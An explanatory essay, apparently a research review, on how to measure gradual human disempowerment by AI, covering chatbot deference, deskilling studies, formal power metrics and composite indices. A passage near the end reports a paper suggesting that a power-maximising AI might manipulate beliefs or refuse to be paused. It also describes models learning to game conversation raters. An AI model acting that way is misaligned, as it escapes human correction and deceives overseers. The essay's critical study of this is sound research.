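The hardest thing to find out is what the person would have decided without AI. People also regret many messages they wrote themselves. If 30 of 100 people regret a difficult message that AI drafted, and 25 of 100 similar people regret one they wrote alone, AI accounts for about five of the 30 regrets. Researchers could estimate AI's effect by recruiting people who are about to make a decision, having them write down what matters most to them, and randomly assigning half to discuss the decision with a chatbot. Three months later, they would compare what each person did with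 what they had written. This would also identify people who acted against their values without regretting it.

### Whether willing deference is a loss

Anthropic observes that users in these conversations voluntarily give up judgement, and that Claude goes along with it. Sharma and colleagues don't regard giving up judgement as a loss in itself, since children reasonably defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. They think even losing a skill is harmless unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values.

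In one conversation invented by Sharma and colleagues, a tired user with a report due has eaten nothing by 1 p.m. and asks the AI to decide what to do. Both sample answers tell the user to eat and then return to work. The one classed as disempowering only gives instructions, while the other adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what seems doable. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their AI grader sometimes classed answers with identical advice differently because of phrases like these. A user who wanted one less decision to make arguably got that from the answer classed as disempowering.

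*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on an ethnographic study of 51 people who use chatbots daily. It claims that people's habits depend partly on whether they feel AI gives them more control over their lives. That feeling is relevant evidence but not conclusive, because the users who approved of being misled presumably felt in control too.

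Deference is easier to defend when people know about it and still want it. After seeing their own figures, 25 of the 52 donors said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it more than they wanted, and four said less. Only six leaned towards having an AI tell them what to do when they asked personal questions, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. So for many of these people, the habit didn't match what they wanted. Nineteen said they intended to cut down on oracle use, but Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they did. Following the donors for a few months would help distinguish those who chose to defer from those who found it hard to stop.

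Deferring to a chatbot can suit each person and still shift influence within society. Suppose a million people a year ask the same chatbot whether to leave their jobs, and its advice makes an extra 3% of them resign. All 30,000 may be happy with the decision, but the company that trained the chatbot would have influenced the decisions of more people than any friend or newspaper columnist could, perhaps without knowing it. Researchers could detect this only by comparing the decisions of many users with those of similar people who had asked someone else.

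## Testing what people can still do when AI is taken away

Conversation records can show that someone relies on a chatbot, but not how they would manage without it. The most direct way to measure dependence is therefore to take the AI away. Researchers have done this with doctors, students, programmers and lawyers, and the results have been mixed.

### Three measurements

A full withdrawal test measures performance three times: without AI before people start using it, with AI, and without AI again after a period of use. The *benefit* is the second score minus the first. *Deskilling*, the loss of unaided ability, is the first score minus the third.

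Suppose a translator finishes 10 pages a day before using AI, 25 with it, and 8 without it a year later. The benefit is 15 pages a day and the deskilling is 2. If the AI fails, output drops by 17 pages a day, the sum of the two. Most of that drop is the lost benefit, but a manager who saw only the drop might think the translator had forgotten how to translate.

Subtracting a person's unaided test score after a year of AI use from their score before it works for experienced people, whose skill would otherwise have stayed about the same. Trainees would normally improve over the year, so one whose score hasn't changed has missed a year's progress. Measuring that loss requires a comparison group of trainees who learn without AI.

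### Colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how using AI affected doctors' unaided work at four Polish centres. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study in detail.

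The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

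Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. But one known change in the patients should have raised detection, because the share of men rose from 38% to 45% and men are more likely to have adenomas. Zhou points out that it isn't clear that chance alone decided which of the later patients were examined without AI. Zhou also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, so they may have hurried through the unaided examinations.

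*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before using AI, while using it and after giving it up. It measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

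| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors gained 7.6 points while they had AI. They seem to have kept some of that gain after AI was taken away, but the part they kept almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The researchers found no significant deskilling in either group.

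This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it seems. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also had about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

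Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a Japanese centre that had AI in only half its examination rooms. Their detection rate without AI did not decline over three years, so switching between working with and without AI is not enough to cause deskilling. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team cautions that studies of this question differ too much in length, population and method to allow a definite conclusion.

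Even if the Polish result is right, hospitals might be better off with AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of over 334,000 American colonoscopies also found a benefit. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when doctors use it and lowers it by six when they don't, a hospital finds more adenomas overall if it uses AI in at least 43% of examinations.

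Deskilling can also make AI's benefit look larger than it is, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. If, for example, doctors found adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI, 30% with it and 22% without it afterwards, a trial that compared only the last two figures would show a benefit of eight percentage points, when the real benefit was two.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. One group worked on fractions or reading questions for about ten minutes with an AI assistant that gave correct answers on request, while a control group had no AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone.

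| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a test given before anyone had access to the AI. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in how often they skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

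In that experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may already have been less willing to make an effort.

The control group had also just practised on 11 similar problems, while many in the AI group had not, so the gap may come more from missing that practice than from losing ability. Participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, which gave them little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but they tested people only right after removing the AI and acknowledge that the effect may not last. Testing the same people a day later, with a bonus for correct answers, would show whether it lasts.

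### Learning with AI

How much students seem to learn with AI depends heavily on whether they can use it in the exam. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 participants. Where students could use AI in the exam, those with access scored 0.76 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student past about three quarters of the class. Where they couldn't, the difference was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. A school that allows AI in its exams may therefore mistake the benefit of using AI for learning.

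An average effect near zero can include both gains and losses. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which an ordinary chatbot raised pupils' marks in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their marks in an exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints avoided the loss.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also better in style and relevance. More of the students allowed to use AI broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest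 part of the gain.

Unlike Liu's participants, these students knew a test was coming and that their pay depended on how well they did. Most who used AI asked it to explain concepts, and access to it led students to spend less time drafting and more time reading. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays at first, but the improvement disappeared once they no longer had AI. Yao reports a similar pattern in an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers learned a new code library. AI lowered quiz scores on average, but those who asked it for explanations still learned the material.

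How AI affects skill may also depend on experience. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, randomly gave some of 133 American patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the tool raised draft quality by 0.38 standard deviations after 90 days. The lawyers then reviewed a patent without AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more spread out, so AI may have helped some to learn and kept others from learning.

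Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the whole study, and only 24 junior lawyers completed the unaided review, seven of them in the control group. With groups that small, a simple comparison could miss a gain or loss of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Google supplied the tool and the funding. Even so, the design shows why good drafts are poor evidence of skill. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

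A trial at the University of Minnesota with about 100 law students was more encouraging. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that those who used AI early in a project also did well later, when they no longer had it. But the trial covered only one project, so it doesn't show the effects of years of use.

Yao looked for effects over several years in the records of 10,419 people who practise on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Those whose practice resembled AI-assisted work, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections, improved less, by about 6% of the average gain. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant among people who had also qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao couldn't see who used AI, and the shift in practice style didn't coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT,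 so this is weak evidence that AI use caused the difference.

### When the service goes down

Studies that ask volunteers to give up AI probably miss the people who depend on it most, and the times when they depend on it most. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without chatbots. The participants postponed tasks, accepted lower quality and often underestimated how long things would take. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week.

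An outage avoids this problem because nobody chooses to take part. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month after the data protection authority intervened. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italian programmers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to the summary in *Beyond Code* (2025), losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output, and less experienced programmers improved. But programmers could still use other AI tools, and few people had had time to become dependent on ChatGPT, which was only four months old. The same test might have a very different result today.

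Yao cites evidence from a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes failed. During these outages, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, although some of the improvement may have come from ordinary experience.

During an AI outage, a firm can measure the total drop in its output. To separate the lost benefit of AI from deskilling, it also needs comparable records from before it adopted AI, which many firms won't have kept. The drop can also be misleading on its own, because some of the work may only be delayed. If a team that normally finishes 20 jobs a day manages only 12 during a two-day outage, it loses 16 jobs. If it then finishes 24 a day for four days once AI is back, it makes up all 16. This shows that the work could wait, but not that the staff could do it without AI.

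The cause of the outage also matters. When the internet company Cloudflare failed in November 2025, ChatGPT went down along with many other services, so a firm's lost output that day can't all be attributed to losing AI. When Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June 2026, customers could still use older models or those of other companies. A firm that switched suppliers within an hour doesn't depend on Anthropic, but it may still depend heavily on AI.

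The most informative outage would be long and affect only AI. Researchers could compare firms that used the AI service heavily with similar firms that hardly used it, and follow both until they had cleared the backlog from the outage. They would also need to ask each firm what it used instead during the outage.

### The satellite navigation argument

Many drivers can no longer find their way across a city without satellite navigation, and few of them mind. One argument is that losing a skill does no harm if the tool that replaces it is cheap, reliable and always available. People stopped doing long division by hand for the same reason and spent the time on something better.

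This is a good argument for many uses of AI. A manager who can no longer format a spreadsheet unaided may lose an hour twice a year when the service is down, but the AI saves far more time overall. Yao accepts that losing routine skills looks harmless when AI is always available and reliable, but argues that the loss matters where AI is absent or performs worst.

People may need the skill to notice when the tool is wrong. A driver can see that a navigation app has chosen a closed road, but a mistake in a contract may go unnoticed for years. Suppose AI makes a serious error in 2% of contracts. A lawyer who catches 80% of those errors misses four per 1,000 contracts, while one who is out of practice and catches 40% misses 12. The loss of skill triples the number of bad contracts even if the AI is always available. But if the AI improves until it makes errors in only 0.5% of contracts, the out-of-practice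 lawyer misses just three. How much the loss of skill matters therefore depends on the AI's error rate as well as the lawyer's ability.

Some skills are also needed for learning others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which pupils need for algebra even if they never add them by hand again. Brookings argues that much of today's gain from AI in the professions comes from people who built their expertise before it existed. If beginners don't acquire the same judgement, a test of current staff could look reassuring until those experts retire.

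Finally, AI systems, unlike satellite navigation, can be used to decide matters such as benefits claims. An organisation that can't work without an AI system has little power to refuse when the supplier raises the price or changes how the system makes decisions. In that case, dependence reduces human influence even if the system is reliable.

### Whether an office could go back

An institution can lose the ability to work without AI even if none of its employees has lost any skill. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. Before AI, 40 caseworkers handled 25 claims each. Now ten caseworkers handle all the claims with AI. Without it, each could handle 20, so the office could process only 200 claims a week. Of the 800 claims it could no longer handle, 750 are due to having 30 fewer caseworkers and only 50 to the remaining ten working more slowly, so testing those ten individually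 would miss most of the lost capacity.

To find out whether it could restore human decision-making, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend, an office could check four things.

| What to check | How to test it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Count the people who can decide a case correctly without AI | Job titles |
| Records | Have a team decide old cases, and explain earlier decisions, from the files alone | Files that staff can find only through the AI system |
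| Time | Estimate how many cases the office could handle after a day, a month and six months | A one-day drill that staff get through by working late |
| Cost | Add up recruitment, training, overtime and the harm to people who have to wait | Savings from cancelling the AI contract |

Recovery can take longer than it first appears. At 20 claims a week each, the office would need 50 caseworkers. If the first five recruits started in week 13 and five more joined every week, it would have enough in week 20. By then 12,400 claims would be waiting, and clearing them would take more than 50 caseworkers. How long they have to wait may be the most important figure for claimants.

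Some guidance already relies on people being able to take over from AI. Samuel Oluwatobi Atiku reviewed 74 official documents on AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. Atiku points out that patients can refuse the scribe only if someone is available to write the note without it, according to AIthropology Lab's *What Delegation Leaves Behind* (2026). A clinic could check whether someone is available by recording how often patients refuse and how long they then wait.

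Regular practice would both test the staff and keep their skills up. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors. The benefits office could pick ten claims a week at random for staff to decide unaided, then compare their decisions with the AI's before telling the claimants. An independent panel would settle any disagreements, since the AI may be wrong. The practice would take half of one caseworker's week. To be reasonably sure of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, the office would need about 200 claims, or 20 weeks' worth, from each period it compared.

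Such a sample tests skill, but not whether the office could find 40 more caseworkers. A recovery plan that works for one office may also fail when many offices use it at once. If 20 offices each plan to rehire 40 former caseworkers and only 300 are available, the offices will be 500 short in total. A government could check for this in advance by having every office list the people it would call and counting the names that appear on more than one list.

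## Judging whether a measure is valid

Most proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that these measures don't separate use that strengthens people from use that weakens them. A scientist whose AI runs exactly the analysis she wanted counts the same as one who publishes whatever the AI suggests. According to the post, it will probably be hard to find any adoption figure that clearly tracks disempowerment. It recommends combining such figures with other evidence.

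Adoption figures can still set an upper limit on dependence. If AI drafts 5% of an office's decisions, officials can be rubber-stamping its drafts in at most 5% of cases. This limit is of little use once AI drafts 90% of decisions, and it doesn't hold if AI also chooses which cases reach the officials.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests also checking whether people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. If so, delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment. A government register could record this cheaply by listing who may overrule each system, what would replace it, and when its use next comes up for review. The entries would describe only formal rights, so someone would still have to find out whether people use them.

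### Asking people, and testing what they can predict

The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in the sector being studied. An interviewer can ask about the last time someone disagreed with the AI and what happened next, which usage logs rarely show. Ten interviews are too few to estimate how common a problem is, but they might reveal, for example, that staff need a manager's permission to reject a recommendation. Researchers could then count how many offices have that rule.

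The post also treats people as more disempowered if they report it themselves. A clerk who says that objections go nowhere is probably right, although people also complain about new technology for other reasons. A report of no problem is less reliable. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that people don't feel growing reliance as a loss, for example when they stop checking an assistant's driving directions because these are usually right. The chat donors also misjudged how often they asked AI to decide for them, which suggests the same problem.

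Another suggestion is to test whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. A benefits office could show caseworkers 40 old claims and ask what the AI decided. If the AI approves 90% of claims, someone who always answers "approve" will get about 36 right. If the office instead picks 20 approved and 20 rejected claims, that person will get only 20 right, so a score of 32 would show real knowledge of the system.

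The test has to measure whether users can predict the things that matter to them. A chess player can't predict a strong program's next move but can predict that it will win. A manager doesn't need to predict every sentence of an AI-drafted letter but should know whether it will promise a refund. Even accurate predictions don't prove influence, since a prisoner may know exactly when the doors will lock but have no say in it. The post's example of an artist comes closer to describing control. An artist has power if they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting an image generator is more like choosing from what it offers.

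### Power on a remote control

The post also recommends trying formal definitions of power from AI research. One of them, *empowerment*, describes how much an agent's actions can determine what happens later. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

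Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is how often the agent takes each action. I is the mutual information, or how many bits the action gives about the later state. The formula uses the p(a) that makes I largest, even if nobody would act that way.

The post's example of an AI that hands someone a remote control without explaining the buttons is a good test of a measure. Suppose the remote has four buttons, each of which always produces a different outcome. If the person presses them equally often, learning which button they pressed narrows four possible outcomes to one, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Empowerment is therefore 2 bits even if nobody knows what any of the buttons do.

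The other definition comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their measure, written POWER, is an agent's average ability to achieve randomly drawn goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

A random goal R assigns a reward to every state. V* is the total reward that the best possible plan would collect from the current state s, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction converts the total into an average per step, and E averages over the random goals.

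Suppose that pressing a button settles the outcome for good, and that each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. The best plan always obtains the highest of the four values, which averages 0.8. POWER assumes this plan even for someone who doesn't know what each button does, so that person also scores 0.8. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues discuss the same problem with lotteries. Some choice of ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. So they define a second version, which uses the best plan the agent knows about. Someone who presses buttons blindly scores 0.5 on this version.

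Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take people's limits into account from the start. They criticise empowerment for leaving out goals and for ignoring that people reason imperfectly. For each possible goal g, they estimate C_g, the chance that the person would attain it if they tried (discounted for delay), and then combine the chances:

individual power = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

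The exponent ζ controls how much extra weight reliable success gets. Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural choice, but the table uses 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The table also treats each of the four outcomes as a possible goal.

| What the person knows | Empowerment | POWER, best possible plan | POWER, plan the person would use | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four buttons | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
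| Two of the buttons | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.73 | 1.6 bits |
| None of the buttons | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Nothing correctly, because someone secretly rewired every button | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.4 | None, as every attempt fails |

Empowerment and the standard version of POWER are the same in every row because they depend only on the remote control, while the other two measures also depend on the person holding it. Rewiring is worse than ignorance because someone who presses at random sometimes gets what they want most, while someone who trusts the old labels never does.

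Oberman objects to POWER because it depends on how one draws the random goals. Suppose three buttons adjust a lamp and a fourth calls an ambulance. If all four outcomes count equally, losing the ambulance button lowers POWER by no more than losing a lamp button. Anyone using a measure like this for real people has to decide which goals matter, which is partly a political question.

### Choices that nobody wants

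More options don't always help people get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two AI assistants. One gives a person seven switches that affect nothing they care about. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none. These eight choices per step give an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other assistant lets the person attain one of four goals at any of the three steps, or attain none. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore provide the useless switches, because they score higher.

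A commenter on the post makes a similar point about musical instruments. Someone who programs sound waves directly can produce any sound, but the commenter finds this less empowering than playing an instrument.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a score that researchers could estimate from records of people using an AI system. It compares p, the share of sessions in which people get what they were trying to get, with q, the share in which they would get it by chance:

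score = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose q is 20%. The score is 1.2 bits if people succeed in 80% of sessions and 0.32 bits if they succeed in half, but it is also 0.32 bits if they never succeed. This is because the formula measures how much the outcome depends on the person's goal, and the outcome also depends on the goal when a system always frustrates it. Anyone who publishes the score should therefore publish the success rate with it.

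The success rate is hard to obtain because researchers would have to ask people about their goals before each session. The result would also depend on which goals were listed, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Goals that nobody thought to include wouldn't count, even if the system had made them impossible to achieve.

### Power over people and power to act

These formulas describe what people can do or get, which philosophers call *power to*. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes it from *power over*, the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

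Bales describes three forms of disempowerment. *Domination* is illegitimate power over someone, *incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Moon and Boudreaux use "disenfranchisement" more narrowly, for people dropping out of a collective decision. A person can become able to do more while someone else gains power over them. For example, a translator might triple her output with AI, but her AI provider may be able to close her account without notice.

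Success rates don't measure that kind of exposure. Oberman instead defines a person's power as what they could still achieve whatever the AI told them. Suppose someone follows an AI's advice on nine decisions in ten, and the advice is good, so 95% of their decisions currently turn out as they wanted. If the AI began giving the worst possible advice and they kept following it, they could count on at most the 10% they decide for themselves. That figure is pessimistic because Oberman's definition holds the share of advice they follow fixed, whereas people usually stop trusting an adviser who keeps misleading them.

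A measure also has to show whose power has changed. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power across people so that gains by the powerful can't easily make up for losses by the weak:

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is each person's individual power, and ξ sets how much weight the least powerful people get. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one rises to 4 bits and the other falls to 0, the average is still 2 bits, but combined power falls to about −0.1. The formula is valid only for comparing groups of the same size, because adding a third person with 2 bits lowers combined power.

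One person can also lose power to another while the same states of the world remain reachable. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) criticises measures based only on which states people can still reach. If one housemate's AI assistant takes over the thermostat, the house may still reach any temperature, but the other housemate can no longer choose it. That housemate's empowerment does fall, because empowerment depends on the effects of a person's own actions.

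### Trying a measure on known cases

Nobody has a reference point for human influence over a whole economy, but researchers can create one in a single office. They could randomly give half the reviewers the authority to reject AI drafts and let the other half only comment. A valid measure of influence should differ between the two groups, and there is little reason to trust a measure for a whole economy if it fails this test.

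A good measure of influence also shouldn't change when people use AI more but keep the same influence. The office could test this by giving some teams a faster AI without changing their workload or their authority over its drafts. Adoption figures would rise, but the measure of influence should stay the same. The conversation ratings by Sharma and colleagues show how hard it can be to separate changes in use from changes in influence. In their feedback data, signs of user vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor, with moderate vulnerability reaching about 4% of conversations by November 2025. This could be because chatbots were making people more vulnerable or because more people in distress were turning to them.

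Comparing several methods helps if their errors differ. If two measures each correlate at 0.7 with people's true influence, and their errors are unrelated, they will correlate with each other at only about 0.49, so a modest correlation is no reason to discard either. A correlation of 0.95 between two weak measures would be more worrying because it would suggest that they share errors, as can happen when one AI model produces both.

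Even closely related formal definitions can disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each, leaving out useless switches and rewired controls. Their results imply that empowerment and a score based on goal attainment agreed roughly 79% of the time about which of two situations gave a person more power. The two measures would probably agree less often in real workplaces, where software has many settings that nobody needs.

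### When a measure becomes a target

A measure can pass all of these tests and still stop working once people have a reason to improve the number. Suppose a regulator requires officials to overrule at least 5% of an AI system's recommendations, and the AI is wrong 2% of the time. For every 1,000 recommendations, officials must reject at least 50, including at least 30 sound ones. Officials could also comply without reading anything, by rejecting every twentieth recommendation.

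AI systems can distort a target too. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) studies an AI whose objective is a measure of human power. It suggests that such an AI might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused. It adds that it is unclear whether this would be undesirable, because the AI would do these things only when they increased people's total power. That defence depends on the formula being right. If the formula gave too much weight to useless options, such as extra switches, the AI might deceive people to give them more of those options.

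Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using their log-based score to monitor AI systems but not to train them, because training on a measure corrupts it. The same applies to ratings of chatbot conversations. A model trained to get better ratings might learn to avoid the phrases the rater notices while still making people's decisions for them.

A measure can fail even when nobody tries to game it. Well-written comments to government agencies, like well-written consumer complaints, are weaker evidence of concern once AI can do the writing. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) points out that the number of comments also stops reflecting people's effort, even if every comment comes from a real person who agrees with it. An agency that counts comments might therefore mistake an increase for a rise in political participation. Researchers need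 to repeat their tests of a measure as AI changes how people work.

One safeguard is to keep a second measure that nobody is trying to improve. A company that sets a target for review time could also track how many planted errors reviewers catch. If review time doubles and the catch rate stays the same, the extra time probably isn't producing better checks.

### How the main indicators compare

The table applies these tests to the main kinds of indicator. Its entries are judgements based on how each indicator works, not the results of experiments.

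| Indicator | Moves when influence changes | Stays still when only AI use changes | Agrees with other methods | Survives as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption and task shares | Not reliably | No | Surveys and logs differ widely | Poorly: firms can relabel their software |
| Labour share | Partly, and perhaps late | Not always: it depends on who owns the AI | Definitions give different levels | Fairly well: one firm can hardly change it |
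| Rate of overruling AI | Only alongside the AI's error rate | No: it can fall because the AI improves | Later defects may contradict it | Badly |
| Planted errors | For attention, but not for authority | Yes, if workloads stay the same | Defects found later offer a check | Well, if reviewers can't recognise them |
| People in decisive coalitions | For votes, but not for advice | Yes | Voting records may contradict it | Poorly: members can simply follow the AI |
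| Ratings of chatbot conversations | Unclear: most show potential, not harm | No: the mix of users matters | Fair agreement with one human rater | Poorly |
| People's own reports | Better for complaints than contentment | Unclear | Often differ from logs | Poorly, if employers see the answers |
| Withdrawal tests | Only as far as dependence affects it | Yes, if skills and staffing stay the same | Results conflict in colonoscopy | Well |

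Withdrawal tests remain valid even when teams try to improve their results, because to do so they have to practise working without AI, keep good records or retain more staff, all of which make them less dependent. A team could still cheat by putting its best people on duty that day, so the test should be unannounced.

Planted errors and withdrawal tests do best overall, but they take staff time and cover only organisations that agree to take part. Adoption figures and the labour share cover whole countries but do worse. Researchers could combine the two kinds by running the tests in, say, 50 randomly chosen offices and checking which easily collected figures predict the results. If offices with very short review times consistently miss more planted errors, a statistical agency could use review times to estimate the problem elsewhere. It would have to repeat the tests regularly, because review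 times might stop predicting missed errors once offices learned that the agency was watching them.

### Adding the scores together

Combining several indicators into one index is appealing because a single number is easy to report. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose an index of how AI changes the distribution of power among groups such as technology companies and civil society. They point to the Human Development Index, which helped broaden economic policy beyond growth and income. Their own index is still a concept, and they recommend choosing its contents through a process based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

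The index would cover only power that someone exercises over others. It could therefore miss an AI supplier that a whole government depends on but that hasn't yet used its position. Expert agreement wouldn't correct this, because the experts would start from a definition that includes this limit. Kim and colleagues also cite common mistakes in measuring power, including treating it as a single number or reducing it to resources such as money. They address the first mistake by covering several dimensions of power, but an overall score would still have to combine them.

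They follow a handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook sets out ten steps for building an index, including choosing weights and testing how much the result depends on such choices. An invented index of power disparity, where higher scores mean more unequal power, shows why this testing matters.

| | First year | Second year |
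|---|---|---|
| Economy | 20 | 60 |
| Politics | 40 | 30 |
| Culture | 10 | 10 |
| Index with equal weights | 23 | 33 |
| Index with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | 35 | 31 |

With equal weights, disparity has risen by ten points, but if politics counts for 80% of the index, disparity has fallen by four. Both choices are defensible, because people can reasonably disagree about how much politics matters compared with the economy. The index falls only if politics gets more than four times the weight of the economy, and it rises under 80% of all possible sets of weights. A publisher could report that 80% next to the index to show readers how much the direction depends on the weights.

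The choice of scale can have the same effect and is harder to notice. Suppose the publisher rescales the politics score so that 25, the lowest value ever recorded, becomes 0, and 45, the highest, becomes 100. The fall from 40 to 30 becomes a fall from 75 to 25. With equal weights, the index now drops from 35 to 32.

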